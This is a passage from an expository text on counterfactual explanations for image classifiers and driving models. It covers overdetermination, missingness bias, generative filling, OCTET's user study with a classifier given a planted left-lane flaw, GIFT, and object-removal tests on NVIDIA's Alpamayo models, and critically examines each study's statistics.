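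Suppose the network had learned to output "stop" at every zebra crossing, with or without people on it. A perfectly faithful method would find that removing the pedestrians had no effect, but would get no credit for this in any of the 84 frames. A program that ignored the network and always picked the nearest pedestrian would probably score well. Agreement with annotators therefore can't validate counterfactual answers about the network, though it is a sensible measure for a hazard-warning system.

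The follow-up study's model predicted "stop" or "go" correctly in 92.6% of about 272,000 test frames, where always answering "go" would have scored 77%. But for crossing pedestrians, it identified the annotated cause in only 13 of 84 frames (15.5%). This study used a single model for all four kinds of scene, which made the task harder than in the earlier study, where each kind had its own model. Removing objects during training helped in the vehicle scenes but not with pedestrians. Li and colleagues suspected this was because the detector had found 17 vehicles for every pedestrian. The low score could mean that the model often stopped for something other than the pedestrian, or that removing objects to find the cause gave wrong answers about a model that did stop for the pedestrian. The accuracy figure can't show which explanation is right.

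### When either of two causes is enough

To explain why they couldn't relabel edited "stop" scenes as "go", Li and colleagues describe a car waiting behind another car at a red light. The annotators would mark the car in front as the cause. But if it vanished, the driver would still wait for the light. The example also exposes a weakness in removing objects one at a time. Suppose that a model has learned to stop for either reason:

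| Car in front | Red light | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | stop |
| no | yes | stop |
| yes | no | stop |
| no | no | go |

The first row shows the recorded scene, the second shows it without the car, and the third shows it without the red light. The model outputs "stop" in all three. The output changes only when both the car and the light are removed, so someone who tested one removal at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the model depends on both.

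Philosophers call this overdetermination. In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) give the standard example of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the window, so it would still have broken if one of them had missed.

Real networks output scores, so removing one of two sufficient causes may still raise the "go" score slightly, say from 0.02 to 0.04. The Honda method would then select a cause based on that very small change. Its candidate causes were also limited to vehicles and pedestrians, so it could never have removed the red light.

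Overdetermination came up in one of the study's scenes, where a group of people was crossing the road. If one of them had been absent, the car should still have waited for the others, yet masking any one pedestrian gave a high "go" score. Li and colleagues suspected the partial convolutions. Deeper layers draw on wider areas of the picture, so masking one person may also weaken the network's response to people nearby. To check, they painted each pedestrian out of the picture in turn and ran the same model without the mask. The "go" scores were lower, as they should have been. In this scene, the method had identified each pedestrian as a cause only because masking one also weakened the network's response to the others.

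### Removing several things together

White and colleagues built their method, CLEAR Image, to detect overdetermination. They tested it on chest X-rays that a classifier had labelled as showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. For each X-ray, a generative model produces a healthy version of the same chest. The program divides both images into the same segments, replaces every possible combination of up to four segments in the original with their healthy counterparts, and runs the classifier on each result.

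In one X-ray, the classifier's probability of effusion was 1. Replacing segment 4 or segment 11 alone left it unchanged. Replacing both lowered it to 0.43, below the 0.5 needed for the label, so the classifier labeled the X-ray healthy. Replacing segments only one at a time would have given both an importance of zero.

They also did the reverse, putting a single diseased segment into the healthy picture. They fitted a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs, which adds a weight for each diseased segment to a baseline and converts the total $t$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-t})$. For another X-ray, the total was −4.9 with every segment healthy, a probability of about 0.01. Segment 9, with a weight of 11.7, was enough by itself to raise the total to 6.8 and the probability to 0.999. Segment 11 alone also raised the probability above 0.99, so the diagnosis was overdetermined, since either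 segment was sufficient.

By this definition, 17% of the X-rays were overdetermined. Replacing one segment was enough to change the label for 17% of X-rays (the match is a coincidence). Another 30% needed two segments, 24% needed three, and 24% needed four. For the remaining 5%, no combination of up to four was enough. Some X-rays may have needed more than one segment for a simpler reason than overdetermination. If one pool of fluid spans three segments, replacing one of them leaves most of the fluid in the picture. Either way, testing one segment at a time would usually have failed to change the label.

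White and colleagues point out that LIME, one of the most popular methods for explaining classifiers, can't represent overdetermination. LIME switches off random regions of a picture, runs the classifier on many such versions, and fits a linear equation such as $y = k_1 s_1 + k_2 s_2 + k_3 s_3$, where $s_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weights $k_i$ are its explanation. If region 1 and region 2 each give a probability of 0.99 alone, both weights must be 0.99, and the equation predicts 1.98 when both regions are present. Logistic regression avoids this because its curve flattens near 1.

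Joint removal quickly becomes slow as the number of road users grows. A street scene with ten road users has ten single removals, 45 pairs, and 385 combinations of up to four. At the 0.15 seconds per removal that Li and colleagues report for their later model, the single removals take 1.5 seconds and the 385 combinations take almost a minute. That is acceptable for an engineer investigating one failure, but too slow for a warning system in a moving car. It is faster to remove groups that belong together, such as everyone on the crossing.

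### What a network does with a blank patch

The model gave the group of pedestrians different "go" scores depending on how Li and colleagues removed each person. Jain, Salman and colleagues studied this problem in general in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They call it missingness bias, meaning that the output changes because of how someone blanked out a region rather than what it contained.

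Researchers divided ImageNet photographs into 16-pixel squares and blacked some of them out before running ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. When they blacked out a random half of each picture, the network's predictions shifted towards a few labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". It labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. These labels make some sense for a picture covered in black squares, but they are unrelated to what was photographed.

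The network's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least relevant squares first, so losing the important parts of the picture can't fully explain the changes. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels were largely unrelated to the original one. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour or random colours instead of black made little difference.

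Explanations that rely on blanking out regions have the same problem. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 eight times for each picture, using a different colour each time for the regions it switched off. The explanations agreed with one another barely more than random ones would. They then blanked out the regions that LIME had ranked as most important, which should change the prediction quickly if the ranking is right. Blanking out randomly chosen regions changed it about as fast. LIME's rankings may still have had some value, because the test itself uses black squares and suffers from the same bias, so it couldn't be used to distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

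One remedy is to train the network on pictures with missing squares. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out, the bias shrank and LIME's explanations did better than random ones. But what an engineer learns about the retrained network may not hold for the original. The Honda study avoided this objection because it examined the same network it had trained with masks.

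### Leaving the patch out altogether

Some networks can run with a region of the picture left out. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that records the square's contents and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can delete those that cover the pedestrian and run the network on the rest. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer mostly kept its original prediction even when the tokens for large parts of the picture were deleted. When the prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. For one version of the flatworm picture, for example, it was "sea slug".

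Part of the benefit comes from the type of network. Even with blacked-out squares, the transformer showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and deleting tokens reduced the bias further. In a test close to the pedestrian question, they removed the people from 21,634 everyday photographs and checked whether the networks still reported the same other objects. The transformer with deleted tokens was more consistent than ResNet-50 with black patches.

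Later work partly supports this. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies and transformers classify correctly once the masked tokens are removed. These examples were selected, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that transformers can still be badly biased when testers black out squares of an image. Their transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but labelled it "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant parts, although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans the errors tended towards "healthy", even when the masks avoided the central area, where tumours were most likely. This would mislead a doctor who uses such tests to find out what the classifier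 relies on, because blacking out almost any region would seem to remove evidence of a tumour.

They compared several remedies on medical images, text and tables of patient data. Filling the gaps with average colour gave inconsistent results. Their own remedy leaves the network unchanged and replaces its output scores $z$ with $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked picture matches the original prediction for the full picture as often as possible. This often reduced the bias more than retraining the network or making a transformer ignore the masked squares, and it needs no access to the network's internals.

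However, the correction assumes that masking shouldn't change the prediction, while we ask counterfactual questions to find out whether it does. If the mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is the right response to what remains, but the correction treats it as an error. The measure of bias has the same flaw, since it compares how often the network predicts each label with and without masks and treats any difference as bias. The formula has so few adjustable numbers that it can correct a general lean towards "healthy" but can't restore the original answer for each image. It could still hide part of a real effect, and this risk seems especially high for a classifier with two labels, such as "stop" and "go".

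### An unseen crossing and an empty one

Deleting the pedestrian's tokens removes the network's information about part of the scene, but the question is what the network would output if that part showed empty road. A careful driver may slow down if a lorry blocks the view of the crossing, but can go if the crossing is visibly empty. If a driving model still outputs "stop" after a tester deletes the tokens, the pedestrian may have been irrelevant to the decision, or the model may have learned to output "stop" when part of the scene is missing.

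The methods of removing an object differ in which of these situations they produce, and in what can go wrong.

| Method | Situation it imitates | Can be used with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or another flat colour | neither | any classifier | the network responds to the patch |
| Blurring | a region out of focus | any classifier | traces of the object remain |
| Partial convolution | roughly, an empty region | networks built for masks | nearby objects may fade too |
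| Deleting tokens | an unseen region | vision transformers | the network may respond to the lack of information |
| Generative filling | an empty region | any classifier | the result depends on the generator |

Another disadvantage of flat colours is that any fixed colour can itself be information, because cars may be black and houses grey (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). If a tester blacks out a car that is already black, the picture hardly changes, so the car appears not to affect the model's decision.

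Blurring keeps the region's overall colours and removes the detail. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, it biased ResNet-50 less than flat colours did, but the bias didn't disappear, and people could still roughly identify the subjects of photographs that were blurred all over. A blurred pedestrian is still an upright shape on a crossing, so if the output stays at "stop", the blur may have been too weak. Blurring works better for finding a region that matters than for showing that a region doesn't. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a case in which blurring a spoon lowered a classifier's score for "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the sauce did, which suggests that the classifier used spoons as a shortcut.

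Generative filling comes closest to the original question. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) introduced FIDO, a method that searches for a small region that strongly affects the classifier's output and fills the removed pixels with plausible content from a generative model. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO highlighted part of the net around the fish, and an earlier method had missed the net. The classifier had apparently used the net as evidence for the fish.

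Mucsányi and colleagues consider filling the most promising of these approaches, but warn that it is slow. A single fill is also only one guess about what was behind the object. They describe a method that draws $M$ different fills and averages the classifier's outputs,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f\big(x^{(m)}\big),$$

where $x^{(m)}$ is the picture with the $m$-th fill. The average depends less on any one guess, but the classifier has to run $M$ times for every region. It also answers a slightly different question, about the output over all the plausible contents of the region. If the gap is in the middle of a group of people, some plausible fills contain another person.

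White and colleagues make a similar objection to FIDO. A generator that only has to produce something plausible may fill a region with something too much like the original, which would make the region seem less important than it is. Their X-ray method avoids this by specifying that the fill should show a healthy lung. The equivalent for the pedestrian is to specify an empty crossing. The 2026 tests of Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models use photorealistic removal of this kind, with checks on the edited frames.

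## A turn-right classifier with a hidden flaw

Li, Chan and Chen could check their method only against people's opinions, because nobody knew what their network relied on. Researchers who build a flaw into a classifier avoid this problem, because they know what an explanation should reveal. A team at Valeo.ai, the AI lab of the French car-parts maker Valeo, trained a network to decide from a dashcam picture whether the car can turn right. They used BDD-OIA, a set of about 20,000 driving scenes labelled with the actions open to the driver. Before training, they relabelled pictures with vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right", so the network learned to react to those vehicles as well as to real obstacles.

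Anyone who suspected this flaw could test for it with a what-if question, by removing the cars on the left and running the network again. But people rarely test for flaws they don't suspect. A smallest-change question may help because the search finds the change for them.

### New colours, same layout

An earlier method from the same laboratory could not have exposed this flaw. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, studied a classifier that chooses between moving forward and stopping. A segmentation network first labels every pixel of the photograph as one of 20 kinds of thing, such as road, car or building. An encoder then computes a style code for each kind, a list of numbers that describes how things of that kind look in this picture. From the map of labels $S$ and the codes $z_1, \dots, z_N$, a generative model $G$ can redraw the scene. The search changes only the codes:

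$$\min_{z} \; \ell\big(f(G(S, z)), y'\big) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{N} \lVert z_c - z_c^{I} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $y'$ is the target label and $z^{I}$ holds the codes of the original picture. This is the usual recipe for a smallest-change question, except that it measures distance between codes instead of pixels. The generator draws only fairly realistic scenes, which makes invisible adversarial changes much less likely. The search flipped the classifier's answer for more than 99.5% of pictures.

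For one picture labelled "stop", the search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car in front. To find out whether both changes were necessary, Jacob and colleagues repeated the search with only the traffic-light code free to change. Changing the light alone was enough to produce "move forward", even though a stopped car still blocked the way. When they let only the code for buildings change, green or red gleams on the facades could also flip the answer.

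But $S$ never changes, so every car keeps its place and outline. STEEX can repaint a car or dim its lights, but it cannot move, remove or add one. If the turn-right classifier reacts to the mere presence of cars on the left, STEEX cannot show the scene without them. At best it might change their appearance, and a viewer would probably conclude that the colour of cars mattered. All cars in a picture also share one code, so the search can't change those on the left without changing those on the right. Jacob and colleagues left moving, adding and removing objects to future work.

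### Forty blobs

The laboratory's next method, *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022), gives each object its own numbers. It uses a generative model called BlobGAN, which describes a street scene as 40 blobs. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, proportions and rotation, and 256 more for its style. BlobGAN draws the blobs as ellipses on a canvas and turns the canvas into a realistic picture. A blob whose size is zero or less doesn't appear, so the search can delete a car by shrinking its blob or add one by enlarging a blob that wasn't visible.

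BlobGAN learned from driving pictures alone, without labels for what its blobs should represent. It was trained to generate pictures that a second network couldn't distinguish from real ones, and particular blobs came to represent particular things. To find the blobs that represented cars, Zemni and colleagues removed each blob from 200 generated scenes and counted how many car pixels disappeared. Six of the 40 blobs were very likely cars. Blob 30 was usually a car in the middle of the picture, and blob 35 a car on the right.

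To explain a real photograph, the program must first find the blobs that reproduce it. An encoder makes a rough guess, and gradient descent then refines the guess until the redrawn copy resembles the photograph. The copy must also produce similar activations in one of the classifier's later layers. The classifier gave the copy and the photograph the same answer in 91.3% of cases with this requirement and 73.0% without it.

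Even at 91.3%, the classifier's answer changes for about one picture in eleven before the search for a counterfactual begins. The copies also differ from the photographs in small ways unrelated to the classifier. Zemni and colleagues name this as the main reason their counterfactual images sometimes contain scattered changes. They found few such changes when they started from generated scenes, which need no copying. It is therefore safer to compare a counterfactual image with the redrawn copy than with the photograph.

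Once it has the copy, the program searches for the opposite answer:

$$\min_{\phi, \psi} \; \ell\big(f(G(\phi, \psi)), y'\big) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{40} \Big( \lVert \phi_k - \phi_k^{q} \rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_k - \psi_k^{q} \rVert_1 \Big).$$

Here $\phi_k$ holds the five spatial numbers of blob $k$, $\psi_k$ holds its style, and $q$ marks the values in the copy. The L1 norm, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$, sums the absolute values of the changes, whereas STEEX summed their squares.

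The choice of penalty determines how many things change. Suppose that moving car A by one unit raises the target score by 3, moving car B by one unit raises it by 1, and the answer flips once the score has risen by 3. The L1 penalty is smallest when car A moves by one unit and car B doesn't move, for a total of 1. Each unit that car B moved would let car A move only a third of a unit less, so the total would rise. The squared penalty is smallest when car A moves by 0.9 and car B by 0.3, for a total of $0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90$. Squaring makes the penalty on small changes tiny, so the search spreads the change over everything that helps a little. L1 penalizes small changes at the same rate per unit as large ones, so the search changes a number only if doing so raises the score enough to justify the penalty.

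This favours changing few numbers, which isn't quite the same as changing few objects. The sum weights every number equally, so restyling one car thoroughly can add as much to it as nudging dozens of blobs.

Users can also restrict the search to one object by freeing only its blob, or allow changes of position but not of style. In one picture, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, yet the classifier did not output "stop". When only that car could change, the search showed that the classifier would have output "stop" if the car had been closer and its brake lights clearer. Zemni and colleagues then freed other car blobs, including blobs for cars that weren't in the picture. A second vehicle with its brake lights on also produced "stop". They hadn't expected this and thought it worth investigating. A restricted search is partly a what-if question, since the user picks the object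 and the program finds the change. Each counterfactual image takes about 28 seconds, mostly to make the copy.

### Forty volunteers

Zemni and colleagues ran a user study on the flawed turn-right classifier to find out whether people learn anything from counterfactual images. They recruited volunteers familiar with deep learning and randomly assigned them to two groups of 20. Everyone looked at 16 dashcam pictures with the classifier's answers, and one group also saw a counterfactual image for each picture. All participants then guessed the classifier's answers on 12 new pictures, shown without counterfactual images. Finally, they described in their own words what they had noticed, including any "unexpected behavior".

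| | With counterfactual images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 |
| Correct guesses on new pictures | 70% | 52.5% |
| Used the word "left" in their answers | 65% | 0% |

Participants who saw the counterfactual images guessed about two more pictures correctly out of twelve. The p-value was 0.0028, so a difference at least this large would be very unlikely if the images had no effect.

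The choice of pictures explains much of why the 52.5% is so close to chance. Zemni and colleagues chose them so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on the other half. A participant who judged perfectly whether the car could turn right would therefore have matched the classifier exactly half the time. To do better, participants had to learn the classifier's peculiarities, which is what the study was meant to measure. The even split also meant that they saw many more errors than they would in ordinary use, which probably made the flaw easier to spot.

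The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 43% to 82% for the 65% and 0% to 16% for the 0%. Chance is still unlikely to explain a gap of 13 participants to none. The result may also depend on the particular pictures, since the study used only five sets, the same ones for both groups.

The group given counterfactual images also saw more examples. They knew the classifier's answer for each counterfactual image, so they saw 32 pictures with answers, while the other group saw 16. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra examples. A third group with 16 extra ordinary pictures would have tested this. The study shows that counterfactual images are better than no explanation, but it would have needed a fourth group, given heat maps, to show whether they are also better than that familiar alternative.

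The planted flaw is strong, takes only a few words to describe, and concerns cars, which OCTET is well suited to add and remove. Even so, seven of the 20 participants who saw counterfactual images didn't mention it when the form asked about problems. A real flaw might involve a road texture that the blobs reproduce badly, or a combination of several things.

The answers, which Zemni and colleagues published in full, support the count even though it relies on a single word. All 13 participants used "left" to describe a position. Many stated the flaw outright, and one asked whether the training had mirrored pictures without changing their labels, which would have produced a similar fault. The weakest of the 13 answers mentioned the absence of parked cars on the left only as the reason for a guess, and later complained in general terms about parked cars and irrelevant factors. One participant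 in the other group noticed that the classifier did not turn when the lane was free but there was a dense row of parked cars, which may be the same flaw described without the word "left". Rescoring both answers would give 12 against 1, which leads to the same conclusion.

### From single pictures to a general claim

Each counterfactual image concerns one photograph, so the volunteers had to spot the pattern across sixteen of them. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) automated this step in *GIFT* and tested their method on the same flawed classifier.

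GIFT starts with counterfactual images from OCTET. For each pair of images, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, lists the differences. One list included more vehicles in the leftmost lane, among them a bus, as well as a slightly brighter building and a different vehicle in the centre. A language model then reads many of these lists, each marked with the direction the answer flipped, and proposes general explanations. For "cannot turn right" it proposed 13, including dense traffic in the left lane, red traffic lights, a wet road and a bright dashboard.

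At this point the explanations are only hypotheses, and either language model may have invented something. GIFT therefore tests them on photographs, starting with a cheap check for association. Another model reports whether each photograph contains the concept $c$, and the program computes

$$\mathrm{DI}(c, y) = \frac{I(c; y)}{H(c)},$$

where $y$ is the classifier's answer, $H(c)$ measures the uncertainty about whether the concept is present, and $I(c; y)$ measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once $y$ is known. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the answer reveals the concept perfectly. Ten of the 13 hypotheses scored 1.4% or less, and GIFT dropped them.

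For the other three, an image editor added the concept to photographs that lacked it and removed it from those that had it. Zablocki and colleagues then computed the Causal Concept Effect, counting "cannot turn right" as 1 and "can turn right" as 0, so each edit has an effect of +1, 0 or −1. The average effect is the share of +1s minus the share of −1s. They also reported the share of +1s as an estimate of the probability that the concept is a necessary and sufficient cause (PNS).

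| Hypothesis | Association (DI) | Causal Concept Effect | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7% | 51% | 53% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3% | 45% | 47% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0% | 27% | 29% |

For traffic in the left lane, the edits changed the answer in the expected direction in 47% of photographs, changed it in the opposite direction in 2%, and made no difference in the remaining 51%. Traffic close to the car had the strongest association with the answer but the weakest effect, so someone who had measured only the associations would have ranked the hypotheses in the wrong order.

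The planted flaw came second, but it may also explain part of the first result, because an editor that fills a street with traffic is likely to put some of it on the left. Adding traffic everywhere except the left lane would separate the two hypotheses.

An experiment with simple rendered objects suggests that these percentages can understate an effect. Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers, each to detect one thing, such as a purple object or a metal object. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. But the measured effect of the true rule ranged from only 24% to 72%, when it should be close to 100% for an accurate classifier and a perfect editor. The lowest figures were for "metal object" and "rubber object", perhaps because many scenes contained several such objects and the editor failed to remove them all. The 45% for the left lane may therefore be too low, and comparisons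 between hypotheses may favour those whose features are easier to edit.

In the failed case, the true rule was "red metal object". The language model proposed only "red object", with an effect of 43%, and "metal object", with 12%. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the effect rose to 62%. Combinations also mattered for a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young". Changing a receding hairline had a PNS of 5.0% and changing glasses had 16.0%, but changing both together had 25.4%, more than the sum of the two. White and colleagues replaced several segments of an X-ray together for the same reason.

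Zablocki and colleagues also removed steps from GIFT to see which were necessary. Methods that used a language model to suggest possible biases, without counterfactual images, never identified cars in the left lane. GIFT also missed the flaw when the vision-language model described each image separately instead of listing the differences within a pair. On the rendered objects, the same change reduced the number of rules found from 11 to 4. About 20 image pairs were enough for the driving scenes, and as few as three were enough for the rendered objects.

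These results are a good argument for starting from counterfactual images, but GIFT's check for association has a weakness. Suppose wet roads make a classifier less likely to predict a right turn, but the photographs with wet roads happen to show little traffic, which makes that prediction more likely. The two effects could cancel, leaving no association between wet roads and the classifier's answer, and GIFT would discard the hypothesis without testing it on edited images. The check saves a great deal of image editing, but it brings back the confounding that the editing is meant to avoid.

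In the talk *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) compared GIFT with the user study, giving bias detection rates of 0% without explanations, 65% with counterfactual images and 100% with GIFT. The 100% appears to mean that GIFT's list names the flaw, whereas the user study measured the share of people who noticed it. A reader of the list must still recognise that traffic in the left lane, unlike traffic in general, is a bad reason not to turn right. That is much easier than finding a pattern in sixteen pairs of pictures, but this classifier had only one planted flaw, and the researchers knew what it was. The journal version (Zablocki et al., 2026) is a little more cautious, and its title describes a framework "towards" global explanations, where the earlier title had "for".

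### Counting which parts flip the answer

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, reach a general claim by counting. A segmentation model divides each picture into named parts, such as "rock" or "person". The program edits one part at a time, by blurring it, changing its colour or filling it with generated content, and reruns the classifier. For each name $l$, it counts the edits that changed the answer:

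$$\mathrm{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x} \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{label}(S_x^j) = l \ \text{ and } \ f(\mathrm{edit}(i_x, S_x^j)) \neq f(i_x)\big].$$

Here $S_x^j$ is part $j$ of picture $i_x$, and the bracket is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In a hypothetical example, a classifier tells horses from zebras, and half of the edits that change its answer are to a watermark. An engineer who sees "watermark, 50%" at the top of the table can suspect a shortcut without looking through hundreds of heat maps.

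In their simplest experiment, Hinns and Martens gave each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own background colour and trained a network on the coloured images. The table showed "background, 100%" for all ten digits, and recolouring the background of a 4, for example, made the network answer 5. The network had clearly learned the shortcut, but the 100% may be weak evidence of this. If the percentages are shares of all successful edits, as in the horse example, and the program edited only the background, the figure would be 100% even if recolouring rarely changed the answer.

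Raw counts also favour things that appear often. Suppose 100 street pictures all contain road, and editing the road changes the answer in 20 of them. Parked cars on the left appear in only 20 of the pictures, but editing them changes the answer in 15. The table would rank the road above the cars, although the success rate is 20% for the road and 75% for the cars. Dividing each count by the number of pictures that contain the part would correct this.

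Hinns and Martens argue that the counterfactuals in such a table are always correct because the classifier did change its answer. That is true of the edited picture, but the blur itself may have caused the change, rather than the loss of the detail it hid, just as black squares led ResNet-50 to classify pictures as crossword puzzles. Hinns and Martens recognise that the edit has to suit the part of the picture, since blurring changes little in still water but a lot in fur.

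For the turn-right classifier, a basic table would show only that "car" matters, as expected. Hinns and Martens suggest also recording each part's position, which would be essential for finding the flaw. The method would still reveal nothing from a picture with an empty left lane, because it can edit only what is already there. It also edits one part at a time, so it would miss cases where any one of several parts is enough to produce the answer. OCTET can add a car or change several at once.

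Researchers have also looked for general explanations without editing named parts. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) finds a single direction in a generative model's latent space that yields counterfactual images for a whole dataset, though someone still has to look at the images and name what changes. *DEXTER*, by Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), uses no photographs. It adjusts a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate one of the classifier's labels, and language models help turn the results into a written explanation. These pictures can suggest hypotheses about a classifier whose training data is unavailable, but each hypothesis then needs its own what-if test.

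## Removing objects from the scenes shown to NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models

The turn-right classifier had only two answers, so removing a car from the picture either changed its answer or didn't. Newer driving models output a path for the vehicle to follow, so the effect of removing a pedestrian from the picture can be measured as the distance in metres between the paths planned before and after the edit. In 2026, two groups of researchers asked such what-if questions about Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from the chip maker NVIDIA.

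### How Alpamayo produces a path

Alpamayo models take in camera images, write a short text and then output an action. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), lists the inputs as four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, and the car's recent motion. The model, originally called Alpamayo-R1, writes a sentence giving a driving decision and the reason for it, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. It then outputs 64 waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next 6.4 seconds. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the models run in data centres, where developers use them to train smaller models for cars.

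A part of the network called the action expert produces the path by starting from random numbers and turning them, over several steps, into values for acceleration and curvature (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). The same picture therefore gives a different path each time the random numbers change. The next version, Alpamayo 1.5, can produce many paths for one scene but gives no score for ranking them (*Beyond Waypoint Regression*, 2026). Anyone comparing the model's plans before and after an edit must first decide how to summarise a set of paths.

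Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, took the average. If the model produces $K$ paths and $p_{k,t}$ is the position at waypoint $t$ on path $k$, the mean path is

$$\bar{p}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,t}.$$

They compute this for the original picture and for the edited one, and measure the gap in two ways:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \bar{p}_t^{\,\mathrm{edit}} - \bar{p}_t^{\,\mathrm{orig}} \big\rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{FD} = \big\lVert \bar{p}_T^{\,\mathrm{edit}} - \bar{p}_T^{\,\mathrm{orig}} \big\rVert_2.$$

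The average deviation (AD) is the mean distance between the two paths over all $T$ waypoints, and the final deviation (FD) is the distance between their endpoints. Suppose the model plans to be 5, 9, 12 and 14 metres down the road after one, two, three and four seconds when the pedestrian is in the picture. Without the pedestrian, it plans to be at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. The gaps are 0, 1, 3 and 6 metres, so AD is 2.5 metres and FD is 6 metres.

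Both measures discard the direction of the change. An AD of 2.5 metres could mean that the car drove on, braked harder or swerved. Averaging the paths can also hide a change. If half of the paths pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, the mean path goes straight through it. Removing the van may make all the paths go straight without changing the mean path.

### 3,062 edited pictures

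Panda and colleagues used nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. They took one front-camera picture from each of 210 scenes, choosing the one in which an object detector found the most objects. A segmentation model outlined each object, and Google's Gemini image editor removed the objects one at a time and filled in the background. This gave 3,062 pairs of pictures that were meant to differ by a single object. They then ran Alpamayo 1 on every picture three times, with a different random seed each time.

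| Object removed | Number | Mean AD (m) | Mean FD (m) | Times ranked first in its scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 1.889 | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 1.419 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 1.399 | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 1.318 | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 1.022 | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.984 | 5.0% |

A few large changes account for much of these averages. Three quarters of the car removals had an AD below 0.393 metres, but one had an AD of 7.782 metres. Panda and colleagues point out that removing traffic lights, which are tiny in the picture, moved the path more than removing people or cars. That would be sensible behaviour, but removing a fire hydrant moved the path by 0.540 metres on average, which is also more than removing a person. This may be chance, since there were only 17 hydrants, but it raises the question of how far the path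 moves when the edit removes nothing important.

The last column also looks less impressive compared with chance. One object ranks first in each of the 210 scenes, so an object picked at random from the 3,062 has a 6.9% chance of having ranked first. People and traffic lights ranked first only slightly more often than that, and only the large vehicles stand out among the common classes.

The result for coloured lights is more suggestive. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. A car can usually proceed both at a green light and where there is no light, so a model that used the colours of traffic lights correctly would show roughly this difference. But Panda and colleagues could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights, and the red and green lights were in different scenes. A car near a red light might stop or drive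 on, so the model's paths may vary more there regardless of which object is removed. Changing the same light from red to green would test this better, for the same reason that Goyal and colleagues recoloured their bars.

Larger objects also tended to have larger effects. The correlation between an object's area in the picture and its AD was 0.25, so area accounted for about 6% of the variation. The objects that ranked first in their scenes covered 38,706 pixels on average, those that ranked second 13,932, and those below fifth place fewer than 5,000. Panda and colleagues conclude that physically larger objects have more influence on the model. A bus directly ahead should matter more than a distant car, but removing it also requires the editor to fill in more of the picture. Because removing a larger object always meant making a larger edit, the experiment can't show whether the object or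 the edit caused the larger effect.

### When the ranking changes with the seed

In each run, Panda and colleagues ranked the objects in a scene by AD. Only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there across the three seeds, and 14.6% kept the same place. (The paper's text gives 14.6% as the share that stayed in the top three, but its table shows 39.7%.) Among all objects, 5.7% kept the same place.

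They take this instability as a strong sign that the model rarely relies on a single object and responds to the scene as a whole. But all three runs used the same model and the same pictures, and only the random numbers changed. For a given picture, the effect of removing an object, averaged over all possible random numbers, is fixed, so an estimate of it that changes from run to run is noisy. The model may also respond to the scene as a whole, but the unstable ranking is not evidence that it does.

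The size of the noise can be roughly estimated with invented inputs, since the paper doesn't give the number of paths it averaged. If the model produces six paths for each picture, and they vary along the road at a typical waypoint with a standard deviation of 1 metre, then the mean of the six has a standard deviation of 0.41 metres, and the difference between two such means has a standard deviation of 0.58 metres. The average size of that difference is 0.46 metres, even if both pictures are identical, which happens to match the figure for removing a person. Averaging over hundreds of objects doesn't remove this noise, because distances can't be negative and so the errors don't cancel.

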